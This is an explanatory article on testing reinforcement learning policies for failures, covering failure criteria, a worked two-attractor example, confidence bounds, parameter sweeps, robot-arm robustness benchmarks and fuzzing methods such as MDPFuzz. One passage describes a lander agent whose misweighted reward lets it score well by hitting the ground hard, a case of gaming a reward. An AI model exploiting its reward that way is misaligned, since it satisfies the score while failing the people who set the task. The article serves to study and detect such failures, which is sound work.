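# How to find where reinforcement learning policies fail and measure their robustness

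## What to settle before testing a policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent receives some information about its surroundings and takes an action, and a number called the reward scores the result. Training adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time. Researchers have trained agents this way to play games, control robots and drive cars. Training produces a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that chooses an action based on what the agent observes.

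A policy can score well on average and still fail from particular starting positions, under small sensor errors, or against a particular opponent. Software testers, control engineers and machine-learning researchers have built methods for finding such failures, but these methods can give conflicting results for the same policy. Much of the disagreement comes from choices that testers make before the first run, often without writing them down.

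### The policy and its environment as one system

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, and an observation is the part of it that reaches the agent. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an agent that lands a spaceship. The agent observes the craft's position, angle and angular velocity, and whether the legs touch the ground. The state may also include features of the physics that no sensor reports. At each step, the agent can fire the main engine, the left thruster or the right thruster, or do nothing.

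Write s for the state and a for the action. The environment turns a state and an action into the next state, s' = g(s, a), and the policy π supplies the action, a = π(s). (Where the agent receives only an observation, π acts on that.) Once training is over and the policy no longer changes, substituting one equation into the other leaves a single map:

s' = g(s, π(s)) = f(s)

The policy and environment together form a closed loop, a system f that maps each state to the next. A rollout is one run of this system, from a start state s₀ through f(s₀), f(f(s₀)) and so on until the episode ends. If the environment involves chance, f also takes a random input. If the policy network carries memory from step to step, the state includes that memory.

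Failures arise from the policy and its environment interacting, not from the network alone. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a requirement that a test vehicle must not collide with pedestrians. Whether the vehicle meets it depends on the pedestrians' movements as well as its own, so a tester has to run both together.

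The reward no longer appears in f. It shaped the policy during training, but afterwards it is only a score that a tester may choose to look at.

### Why average reward hides failures

Most evaluations report the mean of that score, which can easily hide a few terrible rollouts. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, use costs, which count undesirable events, instead of rewards. They describe a policy with no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost four times the budget. They also found this pattern in trained policies. On a simulated navigation task among hazards, they tested policies from three training runs of CPO, an algorithm designed to keep expected cost within a limit. The mean cost was 19 against the budget of 25, but the worst tenth of episodes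 averaged 139.

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) for the worst tenth of 100 episodes is the average of the ten largest episode costs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends tail measures such as CVaR, alongside worst-case figures, for safety-critical tasks. Tail measures are a clear improvement on a mean, but averaging over the worst tenth can still hide a failure that occurs once in a thousand rollouts.

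Cart-pole, a standard exercise, shows how little failures can change the mean reward. The policy pushes a cart left or right along a track to keep a hinged pole upright. In the version described in *Cart Pole*, from the documentation for Gymnasium, a widely used library of simulated tasks, the agent earns +1 for every step, up to 500. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) put a well-trained policy through 100,000 random tests, and it failed 226 of them. Even if those 226 rollouts had earned nothing, the mean reward would have been 498.9 out of 500.

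Reward can also be the wrong measure of failure. Gross and colleagues point out that a spaceship agent whose reward puts too much weight on landing fast may learn to hit the ground hard and still score well. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) uses low reward as one guide towards faulty episodes but adds others, because in most real settings it is hard to design a reward that captures every functional fault. A tester therefore needs a definition of failure that is separate from the reward.

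### The failure criterion

A failure criterion takes a rollout and returns pass or fail. Software testers call the procedure that decides this an oracle. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni et al., 2025) defines the criterion as a function of the whole trajectory that returns 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure. Under the usual rule for cart-pole, a policy fails as soon as the pole leans more than 12 degrees from vertical or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, and passes if neither happens within 500 steps.

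Even a rule this simple can be coded incorrectly. An episode ends when the pole falls or when the 500 steps run out. The older OpenAI Gym interface returned a single "done" flag for both cases, whereas Gymnasium, as Gross and colleagues note, distinguishes an episode that terminated from one that the time limit cut short. A test program that counted every "done" as a failure would include rollouts in which the policy kept the pole up for all 500 steps.

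The form of a requirement also determines whether a test can refute it. Corso and colleagues separate safety properties, which require that some bad event never happens, from liveness properties, which require that some good event eventually happens. A single rollout can refute a safety property, but no finite rollout can refute a liveness property such as "the robot eventually reaches the goal", because the robot might arrive after the recording stops. Adding a deadline makes the requirement testable. One of their examples requires a vehicle to come within 10 feet of its goal within 100 seconds, and a 100-second recording shows whether it did.

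When nobody can state the correct outcome of a rollout, testers can instead check a relation that should hold between two rollouts. In the spaceship example, the agent should use more thrust when gravity is higher. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the policy, but testers learn little when the relation holds, because a bad policy can satisfy it too.

### Domain, distribution and perturbations

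A test case is the set of conditions that the tester fixes before a rollout, usually the starting state or the environment's settings. The domain is the range of test cases in scope, and the distribution states how often each of them occurs. A cart-pole start consists of four numbers. Gymnasium draws each one uniformly from a narrow band around zero, while Lin and colleagues chose their own ranges for testing:

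| Starting value | Default range, Gymnasium | Test range, Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cart position | ±0.05 | ±0.9 |
| Cart velocity | ±0.05 | ±0.3 |
| Pole angle (radians) | ±0.05 | ±π/60, about 0.052 |
| Pole angular velocity | ±0.05 | ±π/90, about 0.035 |

The test range lets the cart start eighteen times further from the centre than Gymnasium's default range does, but it allows a narrower range of angular velocities for the pole. Even if a policy never failed anywhere in the test range, some of Gymnasium's default starts would remain untested. Readers can easily miss details like this when a paper reports only a failure rate.

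Testers draw starting states from a uniform distribution mostly for convenience. The failure probability is the chance of failure when test cases come from a stated distribution, so it changes if starts in actual use cluster near the centre or an awkward corner. Corso and colleagues name expert knowledge and recorded data as the two sources for a realistic distribution. Without a realistic distribution, a tester can still report that a failure exists but cannot say how likely it is.

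Starting states are only one thing to vary. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, sort disturbances by where they enter the loop:

- The observation may differ from the true state, because of sensor noise or delay.
- The action that the machine carries out may differ from the one the policy chose.
- The environment may differ from the one in training. A walking robot's torso grows from 0.3 to 0.5 in length, say, or the wind picks up.
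- Another agent may interfere. In one of their tasks a second robot arm obstructs the first.

They also include errors in the observed reward, which affect an agent that is still learning but not a finished policy that never reads its reward.

For each of these, the tester has to set a limit, such as sensor errors of at most 0.1. The changes within the limit make up the perturbation set. The tester also has to decide how often a disturbance may act (every step, once an episode, or at intervals) and whether it is random or chosen by an adversary. The last choice matters a great deal because random errors of up to 0.1 largely cancel over a long rollout, while an adversary with the same limit can push the same way at every step. Gross and colleagues treat random noise as a special type of adversarial attack. This is reasonable for testing whether the policy can fail at all, since an adversary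 could pick any sequence of errors that bounded noise might produce, but not for estimating how often the policy will fail in service.

### What to do about randomness

Many simulators draw random numbers, and some policies choose actions partly at random. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) separate this randomness from the test case. They write the outcome of a rollout as c(x, Z), which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The tester controls the starting condition x, while Z stands for all the chance events that the tester neither controls nor observes. In their driving experiments, x is the shape of the track and a failure is any collision with a wall. Each starting condition then has its own probability of failure, P(c(x, Z) = 1), and the overall failure probability is the average of these over the distribution of starting conditions.

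The alternative is to fix the randomness. Betten and colleagues define a test case as a starting state together with a key that determines every pseudo-random number in the simulation, and they make a random policy deterministic by always taking its most likely action. Each test case then always gives the same result, which makes debugging much easier. It also makes the failure region, the set of test cases from which the policy fails, well defined.

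When the random key is fixed, a pass holds only for one draw of the noise, and the same starting state may fail under another key. A tester who runs every start under a single key has in effect tested a different, less noisy environment. Similarly, making a stochastic policy always take its most likely action produces a different policy from the one that may be deployed.

### When a test case is valid

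A test case is valid only if it is solvable. Betten and colleagues call a case solvable if some sequence of actions from its starting state passes the criterion, and they observe that an unsolvable case gives no information about the quality of the policy. For example, if a cart-pole episode starts with the pole already leaning 11.9 degrees and falling fast, it will end in failure whichever way the cart moves.

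Checking that a case is solvable is awkward because it means showing that a good sequence of actions exists. Betten and colleagues run a set of policies on each candidate and keep it only if at least one passes. A single pass proves the case solvable, but a case that every policy fails may be impossible or merely very hard. The method discards it either way, which probably removes some of the most interesting tests. Lin and colleagues instead chose a domain where even the most difficult starting states had a solution, which they confirmed by solving them.

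When the random key is fixed, a sequence of actions may pass only because it happens to suit the noise to come, and a policy that can't foresee that noise couldn't be expected to find it. Invalid cases aren't evidence against the policy, but an operator would still want to know which conditions to keep the machine out of.

### Four questions about failure

Let F be the failure region and p(x) the probability, or probability density, of test case x. People tend to use the word "robustness" for any of four different questions about F.

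1. Does any failure exist? That is, does F contain at least one test case? Engineers call the search for one falsification.
2. Which failure is likeliest? The answer is the x in F with the largest p(x).
3. How probable is failure? The answer is the total probability of F.
4. What shape is F? It might be one solid block or a scatter of isolated points, and it might lie at the edge of the domain or in the middle of it.

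Corso and colleagues define the first three as the standard tasks of safety validation. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) adds the aim of characterising all the failure regions, so that developers can see where a system is weak.

Anyone who knows F and p completely can work out the other three answers, but those answers are not enough to recover F and p. One failing start shows that F is not empty, but it could be a rare exception or one of millions. A failure probability of 1% could come from a single compact region, which more training there might remove, or from isolated failures scattered across the whole domain. Moss and colleagues argue that a good estimate of the probability also gives the first two answers, because the estimator collects a distribution of failures along the way. That is true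 of their method, which models where failures lie, but not of a percentage alone.

### The two-attractor example

Real policies rarely come with known answers to any of this, which makes it hard to tell whether a method has worked. The two-attractor example is a constructed system with a hand-written rule in place of a trained network, simple enough to solve exactly. Its state is a single number s, and the goal is to reach s = +1. The policy and the environment are:

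a = s − s³

s' = s + 0.25a

The starts are uniform on the interval from −0.5 to 1.5. The loop contains no noise. A rollout fails if s is negative after 100 steps.

The action is zero at s = −1, 0 and +1, so a rollout that starts at one of these values stays there. The values +1 and −1 are attractors, states to which nearby trajectories converge. Since the goal is +1, −1 is a spurious attractor, where the policy gets stuck. Zero is an unstable balance point, so any small disturbance sends the state away from it. A rollout that starts at 0.1 moves to 0.125 and then 0.155, reaches 0.72 after ten steps, and is within 0.001 of the goal after twenty. A rollout from −0.1 goes through the same values with the sign reversed and ends at −1.

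To see which starts fail, combine the two equations and take out a factor of s:

s' = s(1.25 − 0.25s²)

The bracket is positive whenever s lies between −2.23 and 2.23. Every start lies in that range, and so does every later state, because a state between −1.5 and 1.5 never leaves that narrower interval. Each step therefore multiplies s by a positive number, so s keeps its initial sign for the whole rollout. Every start below zero fails and every other start passes. (A start at exactly zero stays there and counts as a pass under the criterion though it never reaches the goal, but it has zero probability.) The failing starts cover a length of 0.5 out of 2, so the failure probability is exactly 25%.

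The other three questions also have exact answers. Failures exist, such as the one at s = −0.3. The failure region is the single interval from −0.5 up to but not including 0. All failures are equally likely because the starting states are uniformly distributed. If the starting states followed a bell curve centred on 0.5, the most likely failures would lie just below zero. The mean is also a poor summary here, because the average final state is almost exactly 0.5 and practically no rollout ends near it.

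All the failing starts are valid test cases, because the rule a = 1 − s moves towards the goal even from the worst of them, going from −0.5 to −0.125 and then to 0.156. It uses no action larger than 1.5, while the tested policy applies one of size 1.875 when it starts from s = 1.5. The 25% failure rate, however, depends on the distribution of starts as much as on the policy. With starts uniform between −1.5 and 1.5, the same policy fails half the time, and with starts between 0.5 and 1.5 it never fails.

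## Measuring failure rates with repeated runs and parameter sweeps

The equations in the two-attractor example are simple enough to solve, which gives a failure probability of exactly 25%. Nobody can do the same for a neural network coupled to a physics simulator, so testers estimate the failure probability by running the policy many times and counting failures. In a parameter sweep, they repeat the count at different settings of some condition, such as sensor noise or floor friction.

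### Counting failures in independent runs

The tester draws n test cases at random from the stated distribution, runs one rollout from each with fresh random numbers, and applies the failure criterion. If k of the rollouts fail, the estimate of the failure probability p is k/n. Provided that the runs are independent, k follows the binomial distribution:

P(k failures) = C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval uses this formula to put limits on p. For a 95% interval, the lower end is the p at which k or more failures would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper end is the p at which k or fewer would. Over many experiments, intervals built this way contain the true p at least 95% of the time.

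The 226 failures that Lin and colleagues found in 100,000 cart-pole runs give an estimated failure rate of 0.226%, with an interval from about 0.20% to 0.26%. Smaller tests give much less precise estimates. A hundred rollouts of the two-attractor example might produce 25 failures, which matches the true rate exactly, but the interval would still run from 16.9% to 34.7%. The interval's width shrinks only with the square root of the number of rollouts, so estimating this rate to within one percentage point takes about 7,200 rollouts.

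Even a large test can leave wide relative uncertainty about a rare failure rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports 8 failures in 100,000 rollouts of a language model, for which the exact confidence interval is 3.5 to 15.8 failures per 100,000. When failures are rarer still, testers need methods that deliberately sample failure-prone cases.

If no run fails, the estimate is zero, which is obviously too optimistic. A policy with failure probability p gets through n runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper bound at 95% confidence:

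p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs 2,995 runs with no failures. *REIN* (2026) uses the same bound for language models that get a question wrong on every attempt.

A good policy can easily miss that target. One that fails on average once in 2,000 runs, half the permitted rate, would still fail at least once in 78% of such tests. Allowing one failure raises the number of runs needed to about 4,740. Restarting after each failure until a series has none makes a false pass more likely, because a policy with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing each attempt but a 40% chance of passing at least one in ten.

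All of this assumes that each run adds new information. If the policy and the simulator are both deterministic, 3,000 rollouts from the same starting state are identical.

### Sweeping one condition

A sweep starts at the normal setting and moves one condition through a series of levels, from barely different to clearly too hard. At each level the tester runs the same list of starting states, if possible with the same random keys, and plots the failure rate with its interval.

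In the two-attractor example, the update s' = s + 0.25a multiplies the action by a step factor of 0.25. A larger factor could represent a motor that responds too strongly or a controller that holds each command for too long. With a factor h, the next state is s(1 + h − hs²), and the bracket is negative when s exceeds √((1 + h)/h). A rollout that starts above this value jumps past both the goal and zero to a negative state in its first step.

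| Step factor | Starts that jump to the failing side | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | above 2.236 (none in range) | 25% |
| 0.5 | above 1.732 (none in range) | 25% |
| 0.9 | above 1.453 | 27.4% |

At a factor of 0.9, a start at 1.5 moves to −0.1875 and ends at −1. No start is above 1.5, so overshoot causes failures only when the factor exceeds 0.8. A tester who tried only 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 would have plotted a flat line and might have concluded that the factor didn't matter.

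The rise of 2.4 points is also easy to miss with separate random starts at each setting, because a tester needs about 5,500 rollouts per setting for an 80% chance of detecting it. It is much easier to detect when both settings use the same 1,000 starts, because about 24 of them change from pass to fail and none changes the other way. The paired runs also show that the new failures are at the top of the range, far from the old ones below zero.

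Real systems can have sharp thresholds too. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot arm that assembles parts moved smoothly with a total delay of about 40 milliseconds from sensing to acting. When the researchers raised the inference delay to 60 milliseconds, the arm jittered and performed much worse. They had trained the policy in simulation with the robot's mass up to 30% above or below normal and its static friction between 0.3 and 1.2. A sweep should go beyond such training ranges, because values inside them only test what the policy has already practised.

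The effect of a disturbance depends on how it varies over time as well as on its size. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, Glossop (2022) applied several kinds of disturbance to cart-pole controllers. Scores declined steadily as random noise in the external forces grew. A constant push did more damage than noise at lower magnitudes, and scores dropped suddenly once a controller could no longer hold the pole up. A sensor error that lasted only two steps had no effect, even at very high values. Glossop ran each test 25 times from a single starting state, so the curves don't show how the controllers perform from other starting states.

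Gimitest, an open-source tool from Gross and colleagues, handles much of the programming. Gymnasium-style simulators have a reset function that starts an episode and a step function that carries out one action. Gimitest wraps both so that testers can run their own code before and after each call, for example to change gravity after a reset or corrupt an observation after a step. In a lunar-lander task, Gross and colleagues varied the initial horizontal and vertical forces on the craft, and random tests showed that the policy was especially unsafe when the push was downwards and to the right. In Connect Four, they could test the second player's policy against every opening move. It won against four of the seven opening columns and lost against the other three. Gimitest can't yet run tests in parallel, which is a serious limitation for large sweeps.

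### What current benchmarks found

Gu and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the observations or actions of a simulated running robot. The performance of two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, fell quickly as the noise grew, particularly when the noise appeared only after training.

Benchmarks for robot arms have become much larger. Several build on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. They test vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Most of these models learned by imitating human demonstrations rather than from reward, but a rollout test works the same way for either kind of policy.

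Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, left the tasks alone and changed only the robot's hardware and setup. They varied eleven properties at five severity levels each and ran nine models for 500 episodes per condition, 881,500 episodes in all. For the eight models that they tested on every group of tasks, average success fell from 93.2% with no change to 91.4% at the mildest level, 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the harshest. These averages conceal large differences between models, as the success rates below show (each averaged over the five levels):

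| Model | No change | Camera moved | Wrong control rate | Commands rotated | Noise in reported arm pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 74.2% | 84.6% | 75.1% | 96.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.3% | 77.4% | 41.9% | 78.1% | 97.1% |
| X-VLA | 97.6% | 29.5% | 55.7% | 96.8% | 92.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.6% | 59.0% | 66.1% | 67.3% | 96.4% |
| OFT-Plus | 97.0% | 78.7% | 65.3% | 66.3% | 96.8% |

On the standard test, the five models are within a percentage point of each other. OFT-Plus, a version of OpenVLA-OFT with extra training on visual and other changes, did much better than OpenVLA-OFT when the camera moved. It did no better on faults that leave the camera image unchanged, so it would look robust only if the benchmark were limited to camera changes.

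The good results in the last column may not show robustness, because a policy that ignores the input also produces a flat curve. Three of the nine models, NORA, MolmoAct and LingBot-VA, do not take the reported arm pose as input. OpenVLA-OFT does, but its success rate on one group of tasks stayed the same when Cui and colleagues completely corrupted the reported pose. When they added 2 centimetres of noise to the motor controller's estimate of the pose, success fell to 47%. A faulty sensor in a real arm would corrupt both the reported pose and the controller's estimate.

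The models had learned to give 20 commands a second. At five a second, average success fell to about 15% because the arm followed each command for longer and overshot, as in the two-attractor example. In one recorded sequence of eight commands, the arm moved 4.8 centimetres at the normal rate and 17.4 centimetres, 3.6 times as far, at the slower one. Cui and colleagues had predicted in writing that changes in control rate would do little harm.

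They also checked whether the altered tasks were still solvable. When they moved the robot's base, a scripted controller couldn't solve 14 of 40 cases, but at least one of the models solved 13 of those 14. Discarding every case the script couldn't solve would therefore have removed valid tests.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) concentrates on the scene and the instructions. It covers seven kinds of change, including lighting, wording and the arm's starting position, and *See What Matters* (2026) counts 10,030 test tasks in it. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 69.6% of them overall, with 93.3% for new backgrounds but only 31.9% for new arm positions. Newer models do better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8%, against 98.2% on the original tasks, so the changes still multiply its failure rate by almost seven. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that another model succeeded in 1,935 of 2,000 original episodes and 8,027 of the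 10,030 altered ones. All these figures count any completed task as a success. *RoboPRO* (2026) also measures hazardous contact with the surroundings, so a robot that completes the task after hitting something doesn't get a full score.

A large number of episodes can make a success rate look more precise than it is. Cui and colleagues ran 168,000 episodes at the middle severity level, and if all of them were independent, the interval for average success would run from 76.5% to 76.9%. But episodes of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. When the researchers resampled whole tasks instead of single episodes, the interval ran from 74.2% to 78.9%, about twelve times as wide. The wider interval is the right one for claims about tasks of this kind in general, since the narrower one only supports claims about the benchmark's 40 tasks.

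### Changing several conditions at once

Conditions that are harmless one at a time can cause failures together. In the two-attractor example, a start at 1.8 passes with a step factor of 0.25, and a start at 1.5 passes with a factor of 0.5. But a start at 1.8 with a factor of 0.5 goes to −0.216 and fails.

A grid can find such combinations by testing every level of each condition with every level of the others. With d conditions at m levels each, a grid has mᵈ cells. Eleven conditions at six levels each (the normal setting plus five severities) would need 363 million cells, whereas changing one condition at a time needs 56. In practice, grids work for only two or three conditions.

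The alternative is to draw all the conditions at random for each rollout. The binomial bound doesn't depend on how many conditions vary, so 2,995 clean runs still put the failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for that joint distribution. But those runs may miss a rare combination. If a failure requires three independent conditions that each occur in a tenth of the runs, the combination will come up about once in 1,000 runs.

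*Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) compares single and joint changes. Sawada and Kasahara created 400 combinations of a LIBERO task, a starting state and six specific changes, which affected the camera, lighting, starting pose, image quality, motor response and wording of the instruction. They tested each policy on the six changes one at a time and then all together, at three severity levels. At the middle level, OpenVLA-OFT passed all six single-change tests but failed the joint test in 13.5% of cases. In another 13.75%, it failed at least one single-change test but passed the joint test. These two groups almost cancel out, so the total success rate doesn't show that more than a quarter of the outcomes changed. For VLA-JEPA at the mildest level, three-quarters of the joint failures were cases in which it had passed all six single-change tests.

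Some of these reversals could be chance. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) reports that 40 of 120 outcomes changed when the same trained policies repeated a test on a real arm with objects in the same places. Sawada and Kasahara repeated their evaluation for the three policies that act partly at random, and the share of each kind of reversal changed by less than three points. That doesn't rule out chance, because pure chance would also give stable totals. A better control would repeat identical conditions and count how many outcomes change. However, OpenVLA-OFT is not one of the three random policies, so random action choices can't explain its result.

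### Testing a policy or testing a training algorithm

Everything so far concerns one finished policy. A claim that a training algorithm produces robust policies needs evidence from several training runs, because the algorithm produces a different policy with each random seed. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that runs with similar final scores can still differ in robustness and in how they fail.

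In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, some of the policies trained to insert a peg learned to drop it above the hole and grasp it again at a better angle. This worked in simulation but often failed on the real robot, where it depended on precise timing. The researchers therefore trained several policies with different seeds, added noise to their actions in simulation, and kept the one that succeeded most often. They found that success under noise correlated well with success on the real robot.

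Seeds matter more in some experiments than in others. *HIVE-Bench* (2026) reports three training runs for each of four robot vision systems. The most variable system's success rate ranged from 28.2% to 32.3%, but the ranking of the four never changed. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three reinforcement learning runs with the same objective gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 on one behavioural measure, so a single run could have shown an effect in either direction.

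For a claim about the algorithm, n is the number of training runs, no matter how many rollouts each policy gets. If five seeds all produce acceptable policies, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 45% on the share of training runs that produce unacceptable policies.

Picking the best seed is reasonable for someone who needs one good policy, but the test score used to pick it will overstate how well that policy performs. If ten policies all have a true failure rate of 10% and each gets 100 rollouts, the luckiest will typically show about six failures. *Let's Play Again* (2019) warned of this problem in research on Atari games, where selecting which seeds to report can amount to making many comparisons and publishing the best. Testing the chosen policy again on fresh rollouts corrects for this.

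### Deciding when to stop

Testers like to look at results as they come in because trials on real robots are slow, but repeated looks make an ordinary statistical test produce too many false alarms if testers add trials until they find a significant difference. Each look is another opportunity for such a difference to arise by chance. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* with Barnard's test, a standard way to compare two success rates. The test exceeded its permitted rate of false alarms when they applied it after every trial.

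Their own method, STEP, is a sequential test, so the tester can check the results repeatedly as trials accumulate. The tester first sets the maximum number of trials and the acceptable chance of a false alarm, say 5%. STEP spreads that 5% evenly over the possible stopping points. Before testing begins, it calculates which pairs of success counts differ enough to justify stopping after each number of trials. STEP needs only pass-or-fail outcomes, so it also applies to reinforcement learning policies.

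The number of trials this saves depends on the gap between the policies' success rates. Two towel-folding policies succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each, and STEP would have stopped after 19. For two cube-stacking policies with 0% and 3% success over 500 simulated trials, STEP needed 225 trials per policy, while two older sequential methods needed 329 and 417. For two policies with 68% and 76% success on a carrot-moving task, none of the methods reached a decision in 100 trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to graded scores, which give more information per trial than success or failure alone.

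Sequential tests are better for choosing between policies than for measuring them. A test that stops as soon as one policy is clearly ahead tends to stop when that policy has been lucky, so it usually overestimates the gap between the policies.

### Worst-tail averages and misleading scores

Failure counts don't measure how bad each failure was. Averages over the worst runs, such as CVaR, do, but the tester has to choose what fraction of runs to include. If the 226 failed cart-pole runs had earned no reward and all the others had earned the full 500, the worst tenth of the 100,000 runs would average 488.7, because most of them would be successes, while the worst thousandth would average zero.

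A tail can also be too narrow. In the two-attractor example, a rollout ends at a distance of about 0 or about 2 from the goal. The worst tenth of rollouts averages 2 with a step factor of 0.25 and still averages 2 with 0.9, so this average doesn't show the new failures.

Testers sometimes report the worst condition in a sweep instead. The lowest of many measured success rates is probably below that condition's true rate, because picking the lowest favors conditions with unlucky runs, just as picking the best of ten seeds favors lucky ones. The condition needs a fresh set of runs before anyone relies on the result.

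Averaging within a run can also make a failing policy look good. Glossop scored each cart-pole run by its average penalty per step. Under strong constant pushes, SAC would have ranked last by number of failures, but it scored higher than controllers that were still balancing the pole because it failed after very few steps.

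## Searching for starting conditions that make a policy fail

Running a policy many times shows how often it fails, but when failures are rare, almost every run passes and reveals nothing for a developer to fix. Search methods are designed to find failures sooner by selecting which starting conditions to test. Some select them using the results of earlier tests, and others use the tester's judgment about which ones are hard.

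Failures in the two-attractor example are too common to show how these methods differ. Suppose instead that its starts range only from −0.0015 to 1.4985. Negative starts still fail and all others pass, so the failure probability is now 0.1%.

### Random testing and fuzzing

Random testing draws each start independently of the others. If the failure probability is p, the first failure takes 1/p tests on average, or 1,000 in this example, but about one attempt in 20 finds a failure within 51 tests and about one in 20 needs 3,000 or more. If no run fails, the binomial formula still gives an upper limit on the failure probability. A directed search that finds no failures gives no such limit, and its share of failing tests isn't a failure rate, because it doesn't draw its starts from the stated distribution.

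Fuzzing comes from ordinary software testing, where a tester feeds a program slightly altered copies of earlier inputs and waits for a crash. For a policy, the input is the starting state. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021), in *MDPFuzz*, built the version that most later studies use for comparison. MDPFuzz fills a pool with random starts and then works as follows:

1. It gives each start s in the pool a sensitivity score. To do so, it runs one rollout from s and one from a slightly shifted copy, s + Δs, and divides the difference in total reward by the size of the shift: |r − r_Δ| / ‖Δs‖.
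2. It picks a start from the pool, with probability proportional to sensitivity, and mutates it by adding a small random change. It discards mutated starts that are invalid.
3. It runs the policy from the mutated start and records any failure.
4. If the policy passes, MDPFuzz adds the mutated start to the pool on one of two conditions: the reward was lower than the original start's, or the coverage model rates the rollout as new.

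The coverage model estimates how likely a sequence of states is, given the sequences that earlier tests produced:

p(s₀) × ∏ p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ)

MDPFuzz estimates the probability densities with two Gaussian mixture models (weighted sums of bell curves), one for single states and one for pairs of consecutive states. Pairs are enough if each state depends only on the one before it. A rollout counts as new if its density is below a threshold, 0.01 in the original experiments, and MDPFuzz then updates both models so that similar rollouts no longer count as new. On a driving task, this method took a quarter of a second per rollout, whereas comparing a rollout with 1,000 stored ones took 54 seconds.

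The other pool condition works only if reward falls as starts get closer to a failure. Suppose the two-attractor policy loses reward at each step equal to its distance from the goal. A rollout from 0.5 totals −1.8, and one from 0.1 totals −7.7 because the state takes longer to get away from zero. Starts below 1 therefore earn less as they get lower, which leads the search down towards the failures. But starts above 1 earn less as they get higher, from −0.18 at 1.1 to −0.56 at 1.4985, so the search moves to the top of the range, where nothing fails. If the policy instead earned only a reward of 1 for finishing on the positive side, every passing start would score the same and the reward would not guide the search.

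### Whether the coverage model helps

In 12-hour runs on five models, Pang and colleagues found an average of 81 to 162 crashes per model and reported more crashes with the coverage model than without it. Mazouni and Gotlieb checked that claim in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2024) and found serious bugs in the original code.

The worst problems were in Coop Navi, a game in which three agents must reach landmarks without colliding. The program stored references to the starting states instead of copies. Those states changed during each rollout, so the pool filled with final states. The program also calculated the shifted starts for the sensitivity score but never ran them. In Bipedal Walker, where a two-legged robot crosses obstacles, about 20% of the mutations changed nothing. The code included a version without the coverage model for only one of the four tasks, and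 that version still spent time calculating coverage.

Mazouni and Gotlieb fixed the bugs and reran the original code for a set time with and without the coverage model. The version without it found more faults on three of the four tasks, all except CARLA, a driving simulator. They then rewrote both versions from the published description and gave each one 5,000 tests, including the 1,000 that filled the pool, on seven tasks. This time the version without the coverage model found at least as many faults on every task. It found 33% more on CARLA and 175% more on ACAS Xu, a system that steers aircraft away from collisions.

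The ACAS Xu results varied widely between runs, so the 175% is only a rough figure. But Mazouni and Gotlieb also tried 20 settings of the coverage model and found none that justified using it. Both versions ran the same number of tests, so speed can't explain the result. With a time limit, the coverage model would usually do even worse, because it more than doubled the total running time on every task except CARLA. It probably did poorly because it adds starting conditions to the pool for being unfamiliar, whether or not they are close to a failure.

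Both fuzzers beat random testing on six tasks but only matched it on Lunar Lander, where the policy failed from about 0.5% of starts. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspected that the failures there were evenly scattered, which would give a fuzzer no pattern to exploit. But when they tested four million evenly spaced starts, they found many failures close together in one corner. Part of the explanation may be that MDPFuzz records a failing start but doesn't add it to the pool, so it never mutates failures to search for others nearby.

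*Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CureFuzz, which also rewards novelty but measures it with less computation. It uses two neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained to predict the first one's output on the states seen so far, so a large prediction error marks an unfamiliar state. On average, CureFuzz found 268 crashes on ACAS Xu, compared with 183 for MDPFuzz, and 658 on Bipedal Walker, compared with 126. The comparison did not include random testing, and beating MDPFuzz is now less impressive because a simpler version of MDPFuzz also does so.

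### Keeping the worst case of each kind of behaviour

A search may find the same weakness hundreds of times. Quality-diversity search is meant to prevent this by sorting rollouts according to what the policy did. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) applies two such algorithms to policy testing.

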